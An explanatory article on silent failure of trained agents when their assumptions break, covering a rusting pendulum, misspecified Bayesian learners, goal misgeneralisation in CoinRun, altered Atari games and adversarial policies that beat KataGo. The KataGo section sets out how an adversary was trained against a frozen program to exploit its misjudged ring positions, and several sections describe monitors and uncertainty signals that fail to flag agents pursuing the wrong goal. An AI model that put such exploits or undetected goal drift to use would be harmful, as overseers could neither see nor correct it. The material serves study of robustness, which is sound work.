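# Silent failure of deployed learning agents when their modelling assumptions no longer hold

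## What silent failure is and why a trained agent can miss a change

An AI system fails silently when the conditions it depends on no longer hold but it keeps acting or reports success, and nothing around it signals a problem. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, simulated a pendulum made of a rod on a hinge that slowly rusts. A program has to swing the rod upright and hold it there by twisting the joint. At intervals they copied the program and ran the copy with no further learning, while the original went on learning. On an ordinary pendulum the later copies did as well as the original, but on the rusting one the copies got worse as the rust built up. A copy that had learned on a nearly clean joint had never had to apply the larger forces that a stiff joint requires, so it kept applying the same weak ones. The copy still receives positions and speeds and outputs forces, and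 no error message appears when the rod fails to swing upright.

The pendulum program is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in sequence to reach a goal. Other examples are a network that plays video games, the planner in a driverless car, and a language model that calls software tools. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and in most modern agents the policy is a trained neural network. Many agents learn their policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The pendulum's reward is always negative and comes closest to zero when the rod stands upright and still.

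A modelling assumption is something that must be true of the world for the agent's learned or designed behaviour to work, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Nobody wrote "the joint turns freely" into the pendulum program, but the forces it learned only work if the joint does. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of an agent's training or testing and the conditions it meets in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of large-scale AI risks, points out that a shift matters only if the behaviour relied on the features that changed. Fresh paint on the pendulum's rod, for example, is a harmless shift.

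### Where an agent's world can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, take a single step of an agent's life apart. The world is in some state s. Sensors turn that state into an observation o, the policy picks an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward r follows. The probability of the whole step is a product, where the upright bar means "given":

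p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Four of these factors belong to the agent's world, and each can change while the others stay put.

- Starting state, p(s) at the beginning of a run: a driving program that always set off on an open highway now sets off in a tunnel.
- Dynamics, p(s′ | s, a): the same twist moves the rod less, because the joint has rusted.
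- Reward, p(r | s, a, s′): a delivery company that used to pay for speed starts paying for undamaged parcels, and the same hurried drive earns less.
- Observation, p(o | s): somebody knocks the camera, and the same road now appears at a slant.

The remaining factor, p(a | s, o), is the policy. Wibowo and colleagues count it as a fifth source of shift, for cases where the learned parameters stay the same but the system that runs them changes. This can happen when engineers store a network's numbers at lower precision.

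On this account, constant movement in the environment does not by itself count as a shift. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent sees a different scene every time, but nothing has shifted. If the obstacles start to move at random, the dynamics have changed, even though any single scene looks as ordinary as before. An agent that receives only scenes would have to infer the rule behind them to detect the change. How much performance an agent loses also depends heavily on which factor changed, so a policy that copes with odd camera angles may have no protection against rust.

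### Silent and loud failures

A loud failure produces an error, a stop, a refusal or a request for help. In a silent failure, the agent goes on acting or reports success, and neither the agent nor the system around it signals a problem. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on the surrounding system as well as the agent. For example, a simple alarm on the height of the rod would make the rusting pendulum's failure loud, even with the same frozen program.

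An agent's response to a change may involve noticing, diagnosing and revising. Noticing is registering that something is off, such as the rod ending up lower than it used to. Diagnosing is working out which assumption failed, here by finding that the joint has stiffened and the motor is fine. Revising is changing the plan, here by pushing harder. In practice, these can occur separately. The version of the pendulum program that kept learning revised its forces and held its performance near the best possible, yet it contained nothing that represented rust. It adjusted to the rewards it received without diagnosing the cause. An alarm that fires on strange inputs only notices, so somebody else has to diagnose the problem and revise the plan.

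*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) devotes a section to this problem. It warns that learning systems may perform poorly in new conditions and also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". Its examples include a cleaning robot that learned on factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office, and an agent that overloads a power grid because it confidently misreads a region as short of power. The paper sets two goals for a system in unfamiliar conditions. The system should often perform well, and it should know when it is performing badly. The second goal concerns silent failure, and a system can miss it while meeting the first most of the time.

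### Why the agent keeps optimising

The pendulum program's policy chooses among seven levels of force. For any position and speed, it computes a score for each level and uses the scores to choose one. It always chooses a level, even if the joint is unfamiliar, because it has no other option. A neural network policy likewise returns an action for any array of numbers of the right size, including random noise. An agent can abstain, which means declining to act or reporting that the answer can't be determined, only if a designer adds a way to do so.

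In principle, an agent could use reward to correct its policy, since a rusty joint lowers the reward it receives. During training the reward arrives at every step, but after deployment there is often nobody to supply it. Behdin and colleagues contrast a robot vacuum cleaner in the factory, where instruments can score everything it does, with the same robot in a home, where feedback is "sporadic at best". In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) add that feedback can also stop when supervisors go home for the evening or sensors break.

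Some deployed systems do still receive a reward signal. Recommendation systems see what people click on. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, learns from which suggestions they accept, on a cycle of one and a half to two hours. *Position* criticises the many developers who have a reliable signal like this and freeze the policy anyway. When the policy is frozen, a person watching a dashboard may notice the decline, but the agent can't, because the signal no longer reaches anything that would change its behaviour.

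Many agents compute a value estimate, which is a prediction of how well they will do from their present situation. This estimate can miss a change in the environment because the agent learned it from the same experience as its policy. If the agent trained with a rod on a clean joint, its estimate for a given angle and speed reflects what used to happen next, and stays the same when the joint rusts. The estimate will fall if the rod ends up hanging straight down, since hanging was bad in training too, but it won't fall just because a swing that used to work will now fail. Detecting that failure would require comparing what the agent predicted with what then happened, which a plain policy doesn't do.

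Amodei and colleagues had seen the same thing in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings transcribed noisy ones badly but were often highly confident in the results. They also saw that the problem extends to safeguards. If a car uses a trained vision system to check that its route is clear, that check can fail silently at the same time as the rest of the system.

### A learner that grows surer of something false

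An agent that keeps learning may still fail silently, depending on whether the true model of its environment is among those it can learn.

A warehouse robot might lift parcels with a suction gripper. Its designers gave it two hypotheses: the gripper is sound and 60% of lifts succeed, or it is torn and 30% succeed. The robot starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the ratio of each new result's probabilities under the two hypotheses. The gripper then develops a slow leak, and its true success rate becomes 50%.

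Each success multiplies the odds in favour of "sound" by 0.6/0.3, which is 2. Each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. At a true rate of 0.5 the robot gets about one of each in every two lifts, and 2 × 4/7 = 8/7, so the odds for a sound gripper grow by a seventh every two lifts. On a logarithmic scale that is

½ ln 2 + ½ ln(4/7) ≈ 0.067

per lift, in units called nats (natural-logarithm units of evidence). After 100 lifts with 50 successes the odds stand at (8/7)⁵⁰, or about 794 to 1. The robot now gives a probability of 99.9% to a hypothesis that is false, and more data will make it surer still.

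Chance still affects the result after 100 lifts. The log-odds drift by an average of 6.7 nats, with a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the agent ends up favouring "torn" in roughly one run in seven. The "torn" hypothesis is even further from the true rate, although favouring it would at least lead to a technician being called. After 1,000 lifts, the agent favours "torn" in fewer than one run in a thousand.

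The general result goes back to *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966). If the true hypothesis is among those a Bayesian learner considers, the learner's probability eventually concentrates on it. If it isn't, Berk showed that under certain conditions the probability still concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses, which depends on the model and the true state of the world. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) identifies these hypotheses, for a very broad class of models, as the permitted ones with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average evidence per observation favouring the truth over them. For the gripper, the divergence is 0.020 nats for a rate of 0.6 and 0.087 for a rate of 0.3, and the difference is the 0.067 given earlier. Berk also warned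 that the learner need not settle on one hypothesis. If the leak had brought the true rate to about 0.447, the two hypotheses would fit equally badly and the odds between them would fluctuate indefinitely.

This is a case of silent failure because the evidence did reach the robot. A gripper with a success rate of 0.6 would manage 50 or fewer successes in 100 lifts only about 3% of the time. In 1,000 lifts, 500 successes would be more than six standard deviations below the expected 600. Any statistician who tested the 0.6 hypothesis on its own would reject it. Bayes' rule compares the listed hypotheses only with each other and doesn't test any of them on its own. Their probabilities must add up to one, so when the probability of "torn" falls, the probability of "sound" rises, however badly "sound" fits the data.

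The error then affects what the robot does. Suppose it also has a slower method of lifting that works 0.55 of the time. Because it is now nearly certain that suction works 0.6 of the time, it keeps using suction and fails to lift five more parcels in every hundred than it would with the slower method. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies agents that act, observe the consequence and update a model that may be wrong. Economists use such agents to describe people with mistaken beliefs. In some cases the agent's actions never settle down either.

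Letting the robot consider every rate between 0 and 1 would fix this example, but the robot would still assume that the rate stays constant and that one lift has no bearing on the next. A leak that gets worse through the day breaks both assumptions. Richer models can handle more kinds of change, sometimes many more, but a designer can't list every possibility, which is why the leak came as a surprise.

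### Small errors that compound

An agent's own mistakes can also lead it into unfamiliar conditions, even when the world has not changed. This is clearest in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert from recordings. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the harm from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

Say the task lasts T steps and each step costs something between 0 and 1. The agent picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert visits. If J(π) is the agent's total expected cost and J(π*) the expert's, then

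J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Over the whole run, the agent makes on average at most about Tε first departures from the expert's path. A departure can put it in a situation the recordings never covered, where it may do badly on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying these gives T²ε, which is 100 for an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps. If each mistake affected only one step, the total would be Tε, or 1.

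A cost of 100 over 100 steps is total failure, so at these numbers the bound guarantees nothing. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) points out that some problems reach the bound, so it can't be tightened in general. For example, an agent that copies the expert perfectly on 99 steps but always gets the first one wrong has an average error of 0.01. If it can't recover from that first error, its cost is 100. If the errors are instead spread evenly, with a one in a hundred chance at each step and still no recovery, the expected cost is about 37. In both cases, a test against the expert's recordings would show 99% agreement.

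The proposed remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner choose the actions. The expert then labels the situations the learner reached with the right action, and the learner trains on the enlarged collection. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the improvement is large, but if mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

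*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reports that when actions come from a fixed menu, such as words or chess moves, a suitable training objective can sometimes remove the compounding of errors. Its own result is that for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, much faster than the square. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves, if the imitator is a smooth and deterministic function of the state and the expert's recordings cover too narrow a range. On a test system designed to be hard, applying no control eventually beat every learned policy. More elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, did much better than plain copying.

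All of this is distribution shift in the broader sense, though Wibowo and colleagues would not call it that, because no rule of the world has changed. As with the pendulum, the agent is in a situation its training never covered, and its policy keeps returning actions.

### What observations alone cannot reveal

In the cases described so far, anyone who looked in the right way could have found evidence of trouble, but one kind of change produces no such evidence.

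Suppose the routing agent in the earlier delivery company example never sees the accounts. When the company changes what it pays for, the streets, parcels and sensors stay the same, and only the link between actions and reward differs. The agent's first observations therefore have the same probabilities before and after the change. Because the policy depends only on what the agent observes, its actions also have the same probabilities, and so do the states that follow. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the complete record of observations and actions has the same distribution in both cases.

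A detector can use this record to decide whether to raise an alarm. If it raises an alarm in a share q of runs before the change, it must do so in the same share q afterwards. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases in which it raises an alarm. Given one run from each world, it will be right, on average, ½(1 − q) + ½q = ½ of the time. This is true however the detector works, so a bigger network or a longer record makes no difference.

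The same limit applies to systems that only predict. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states that without access to the correct answers, only changes that alter the inputs can be detected. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this on about 1.4 million consumer loans. The model had learned from loans made in 2008, and four monitors tracked its inputs and predictions over the next ten years. Altering only the record of who defaulted had no effect on any monitor in any of the ten years. This was certain in advance because the monitors never read the defaults, and Solozobov treats it as a check on the software. Solozobov also disturbed the applicants' data, and the monitors gave the same readings whether or not the defaults changed as well. An alarm from this type of monitor therefore doesn't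 show whether a change in the applicants is harmless or has also ruined the predictions.

Many methods for coping with new conditions assume that the inputs may change but their relationship to outcomes stays the same. Nobody can test that assumption without observing outcomes, and Amodei and colleagues named it as a possible source of silent failures.

Kazemipour and colleagues define, for any world, the set of worlds that an agent could never tell apart from it because they differ only in rewards the agent never observes. They advise planning for the worst world in that set. In their example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold, or left to something it will never see, which may be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The cautious agent takes the gold and misses the treasure if there was one. This approach works for rewards that were always hidden, but a reward that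 the agent observed throughout training and that changed afterwards is harder to handle, because the agent has no reason to treat it as unknown.

The limit is strict, but it applies only when the observations keep exactly the same distribution whatever the agent does. Many changes that look hidden at first don't meet that condition. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and whose camera reports its side correctly. After a change, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored. Its first observation is still "left" 70% of the time, so that observation can't reveal the change. But when the agent moves, the picture moves the wrong way, which makes the change detectable. The rust on the pendulum was easier to detect, because every push left the rod moving more slowly than it would have on a clean joint, and the program received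 that speed at every step. The delivery company can't detect its change however much it drives, so somebody has to check what the deliveries actually earned.

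## Game-playing agents in altered worlds

In a computer game, a researcher can change one rule, leave the rest alone and count how often a trained agent still succeeds. Wibowo and colleagues did this in June 2026 on a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target. The agent moves one cell at a time and sees only the cells around it. They tested three widely used learning algorithms:

- DQN (deep Q-network) learns a score for every action in each situation and mostly picks the action with the highest score.
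- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy and a value estimate side by side, and strengthens actions that turn out better than the estimate predicted.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains the same two parts but limits how far the policy can change in one update.

Each agent made 400 attempts, called episodes, to reach the target, and the change came after episode 250. The agents kept learning and receiving rewards after the change, until the last episode. The table gives success rates, averaged over five runs, for the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

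| Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom | 96% → 55% | 81% → 72% | 73% → 59% |
| Obstacles that stood still now move one cell per step | 96% → 80% | 81% → 59% | 73% → 46% |
| Rewards have a new scale | 96% → 75% | 81% → 63% | 73% → 68% |
| The agent's view is offset by one cell in both directions | 96% → 44% | 81% → 56% | 73% → 76% |

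Based on the study's overall averages, DQN would have succeeded in about 99% of those last 150 episodes if nothing had changed. PPO rose from 73% to 76% with the offset view, but it was still improving at episode 250 and its average ended up lower than in runs without a change, so the rise doesn't show that the offset view was harmless. No algorithm was the most robust to every change. DQN, for example, coped best with moving obstacles but worst with the offset view.

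Before the reward scale changed, the agent lost 0.0001 points for each step and 10 for hitting an obstacle, and earned 10 for reaching the target. Afterwards it lost 0.1 for each step and 1 for hitting an obstacle, and earned 1 for reaching the target, so a trip of more than ten steps lost more points than the target earned. As in the delivery company example, a frozen policy would have kept acting as before, so DQN fell from 96% to 75% because it continued to learn.

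Wibowo and colleagues recorded the agents' success, but not their value estimates or how sure they were of their actions, so it is an inference that these failures were silent. Even the success rate was slow to show trouble, because it was a moving average over 50 episodes and one failure could lower it by at most two percentage points. When the starting side changed, DQN's average fell by exactly two points at the next episode, which can only happen if all five runs failed, yet on a graph the drop would look like noise. The averaging also mixes some earlier successes into the "after" figures, which makes the drops in the table look smaller than they were. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* recommends tracking performance over time while an agent acts, but this only helps an observer if the averaging window is short.

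### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from an older paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the level. The game keeps generating new levels, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't work. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

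Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. In training, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward, so the agent could learn either, and going right was apparently easier to learn. If the agent had lost its skills instead, it would have died or got stuck, and anyone watching would have noticed the failure.

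One way to estimate whether an agent is still pursuing a goal is to compare how probable its path would be for an agent heading towards some goal with how probable it would be for an agent following an arbitrary rule. In a small gridworld, this comparison gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, but only 7% for an agent that got stuck when its own starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

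An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small gap may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A mediocre player trying to get the coin might have a similar success rate, so the 59% figure doesn't reveal that the agent isn't pursuing the coin.

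When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation, because an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as its guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. It is therefore hard to know in advance how much variation is enough, and someone first has to guess that the reward's position will matter.

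### Signs in the agent's own outputs

Researchers looked for signs of trouble in what the CoinRun agent computed, which they had not done for the gridworld agent. Langosco and colleagues computed the agent's value estimate, its own prediction of success, for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Someone monitoring this estimate would therefore have seen no sign of trouble as the agent ran past the coin.

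A second test did produce a sign of failure. The researchers made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the value estimate peaked just before the wall and was lower afterwards. The policy had learned the wrong goal of moving right, and the value estimate had learned a different wrong goal, being next to the wall. Anyone plotting the estimate would have seen it fall while the agent carried on, but this would have revealed only the mismatch at the wall and nothing about the coin.

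Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent's uncertainty about its actions could serve as a warning. Their CoinRun agent handed control to an expert agent whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. They tried five measures of uncertainty, such as the probability of the most likely action, each on 1,000 levels. The agent called for help mostly at the far right wall, when it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin mid-level. Calling for help at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five measures, and about as well as a separate anomaly detector.

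To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained a second program directly on the altered levels to decide when to call the expert. Given the raw screen, this program called 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never without it. Given only the agent's internal features, it called 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, apparently using ledges as its cue. They suggest that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all, which may be too strong. When Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced the value estimate at the end of a level, the coin showed up along with the wall, so a similar agent's features may carry a trace of the coin too weak to be useful.

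Uncertainty can also raise false alarms. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured the entropy of policies for eight games from Procgen, the collection that includes CoinRun. Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability evenly over many actions. An entropy threshold would have flagged six of the eight games' policies as unsettled, including the one for Miner, which scored 5.1 times as much as random play on new levels. Across the games, between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects, such as Miner's three ways of moving left.

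Watching how the agent moves may not help either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, some of them in two stages with a different goal in each. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Nothing in training had determined how an agent should choose between two objects, yet its choices were consistent enough to give each object a score, much like a chess rating. For 89.73% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, compared with about half for guessing. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second.

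It is harder to predict which feature of the old goal an agent will follow. The agents Brown and Young trained tended to follow shape more than colour, but in one maze in the 2021 study, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

An observer who knows the real goal has a better chance of noticing the failure. In another game from the 2021 study, the agent could collect keys to open chests, but it earned a reward only for opening chests. It trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then tested in levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the number of keys an agent carries to check for this behaviour in a similar game. Its test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than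 three keys probably overvalues them.

### Atari games made easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on 17 Atari games and tested them on altered versions of the same games. They changed each game by overwriting its memory during play, and most of the changes made the game easier or only altered its colours. Unlike the agents in the gridworld, these agents were no longer learning when they were tested.

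In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves up and down with the ball. In the altered version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, which should make no difference to a player who watches the ball. DQN went from typically winning by 19 points to losing by 15, and PPO from winning by 18 to losing by 15. Blüml and colleagues' explanation is that such agents estimate the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle.

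In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. Removing the monkeys and the coconuts they throw lowered PPO's typical score from 13,525 to 0. In Boxing, changing the player's colour to red lowered its score from 99 to −1.

Some agents still did well in some altered games. IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game at once, won the altered Pong by 6 points, down from 9. Its average score over all the altered games stayed above that of expert human players, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games used for a comparison with people. In StarGunner, DQN's score roughly quadrupled when some of the enemies stopped moving. Agents given a list of objects and positions instead of pixels coped well with new colours but still did much worse under most rule changes.

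About 130 people took part in the comparison, improving on 13 of the 15 games and doing worse on two. One of those two added police cars that constantly chase the player, so it wasn't clearly easier. The comparison somewhat favours the people because, after about half an hour of practice on the original game, they could keep learning during their fifteen minutes on the altered one, while the frozen agents couldn't. But a lack of further practice doesn't explain why an agent that was nearly perfect at the boxing game stops winning when its character turns red.

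The researchers measured only scores, so it is again an inference that the agents failed silently. They do warn that importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's choice, could mislead an observer. For PPO agents playing Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent is following the ball. The weakness has not gone away. *JAXtari* (2026), which rebuilds the Atari games so that researchers can edit their rules directly, describes the benchmark as "far from being solved" despite superhuman scores.

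### Adapting without detecting the change

An agent may not need to detect a change to cope with it. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) built simulated-robot controllers that adjust themselves after every step. The controllers have no separate detection stage and need neither a reward nor human correction.

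Each controller is an ensemble, meaning a group of networks that decide together, and each network sees a different random selection of the sensor readings. If one sensor fails, only the networks that use it are affected. Each network proposes an action as a mean and a variance, where a large variance means that the network is unsure. The controller merges the proposals one by one. If the merged proposal so far has mean m and variance v, and the next network proposes mean mₙ with variance vₙ, then

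k = v / (v + vₙ)

new mean = m + k(mₙ − m).

Suppose a working network proposes a force of 1 with variance 0.1, and a network with a broken sensor proposes a force of 3 with variance 0.9. Then k is 0.1 and the merged force is 1.2, close to the working network's proposal. The controller applies the merged force and trains every network slightly towards it, with larger adjustments for networks whose proposals had higher variance. The network with the broken sensor can gradually learn to propose sensible forces despite the fault.

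Lemmel and colleagues added a constant offset to the reading of one leg's angle on a four-legged robot. Without further learning, the robot could no longer walk. When learning continued, ensembles whose networks each received about 50% or 70% of the readings returned close to their original performance over 100 episodes. An ensemble whose networks all received every reading did not recover, because the fault affected every network.

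Other faults were harder to repair. When one reading was stuck at zero, the ensemble recovered only "to some extent". In a third test, noise grew steadily on two sensors of a two-legged runner, and self-repair let the runner travel farther before collapsing. The researchers have not yet tested mixed faults in several sensors or used the method on a physical robot.

The method depends on affected networks outputting high uncertainty. If the network with the broken sensor had also output a variance of 0.1, the merged force would have been 2, and the sound network would have learned from the error. This kind of self-repair would not have helped in CoinRun either, because every network would have learned to go right and the consensus would have been to keep doing so. *CoinRun* describes a different method, in which an agent kept learning in the altered levels without reward information. That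 agent went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

A robot that adapts to a fault in this way can also leave its owner unaware of it. The robot changes its behaviour without diagnosing the fault, and if it walks normally again, nobody has a reason to replace the sensor. The variances would be a natural basis for an alarm, but someone would have to build it.

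## Go programs that stay confident while losing

The agents in altered games mostly chose each action from what was on the screen. A Go program plays out possible continuations before it moves, but it can still fail to discover that its judgement of a position is wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to outplay any human. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%.

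In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

### How a wrong estimate survives a search

KataGo follows the design of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that won four of its five games against the professional Lee Sedol. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At each of KataGo's own turns in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

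V̄(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V̄(c) is the average of the network's win estimates over the positions examined so far after move c, and π(c) is the probability the network gives that move. S(x) is the number of positions examined from the current position x onwards, S(c) is the number after move c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours promising moves that the search has barely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search favours low averages. When the search budget runs out, KataGo generally plays the move it has examined most.

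Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If 10,000 estimates have independent errors of about 0.1 each, their average has an error of about 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001. If the network overrates all 10,000 positions by 0.9 for the same reason, the average is also 0.9 too high. Every value comes from the network except those of finished games, where the rules determine the winner.

Suppose a group will die unless KataGo defends it now, but the network puts the chance of winning at 0.99 until the capture and at 0.01 afterwards. KataGo examines 1,000 positions that follow a move elsewhere, and only ten of them come after the capture. The average is then

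(990 × 0.99 + 10 × 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.98

and a defensive move with an average of 0.97 looks worse. A longer search would lower the 0.98, because the search steers the opponent towards whatever is bad for KataGo. But it has to find the capture first, and it relies on the same network to suggest which replies are worth examining. With five plausible moves at each turn, a capture six moves away is at the end of one sequence in 15,625. At eight moves, it is one in 390,625.

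Training doesn't necessarily correct the error either. KataGo learns from games against itself, adjusting its move probabilities to match the search's choices and its win estimate to match the results. In Go Magic's March 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator describes this as a feedback loop in which the search produces better play than the network alone and the network learns from that play. The loop can correct errors that come up in these games, but it does little to correct errors involving shapes that almost never arise in them.

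### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a harder opponent each time it won often enough. In the last stages, KataGo searched further.

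The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while adversary stones still stood in KataGo's territory, so that territory didn't count under the computer rules KataGo had trained on. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. The adversary's own network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the board contained enough information to predict them.

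The researchers then banned KataGo from passing early, after which this adversary lost every game. But the ban created a new weakness, because KataGo now had to play in areas where whoever moves first loses stones.

A second adversary, trained against the version with the ban, found a more serious weakness. It places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

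The second adversary also beat KataGo without the ban. It won all 1,000 games when KataGo didn't search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo was allowed 4,096 visits per move, a visit being roughly one position examined. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits per move. The adversary won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

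More search helped KataGo against a weaker version of the adversary. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But the adversary then trained against deeper search, and its traps became longer. At KataGo's last chance to escape, the capture was on average 8.4 moves away, up from 6.4.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It ranked at about novice level on a public Go server, and a novice on the research team beat it. It beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, only by creating positions that KataGo misjudges.

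### The win estimate during a lost game

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. KataGo's win estimate passed 90% before move 10, which was reasonable because the adversary had opened badly. The adversary began the small inner group at move 20 and started to surround KataGo's stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. After that the ring could not escape, and KataGo played on for another 109 moves with no chance of recovering.

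KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly before settling on a loss. By the time the estimate shows that KataGo is losing, no change of plan can save the game, so a person relying on it would have had no warning in time to save the ring.

KataGo receives the whole board at every move, so the evidence was always available. The researchers changed one or two stones in several positions to break the ring without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the positions very differently. Wu hypothesizes that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information along its stones. In a ring, the information can circulate and the network can count the same liberties repeatedly, so a group in danger looks very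 safe. If he is right, the broken modelling assumption is that groups don't loop back on themselves.

People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same public server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

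### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings, and they later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 of its games against a new KataGo network using 1,600 search visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

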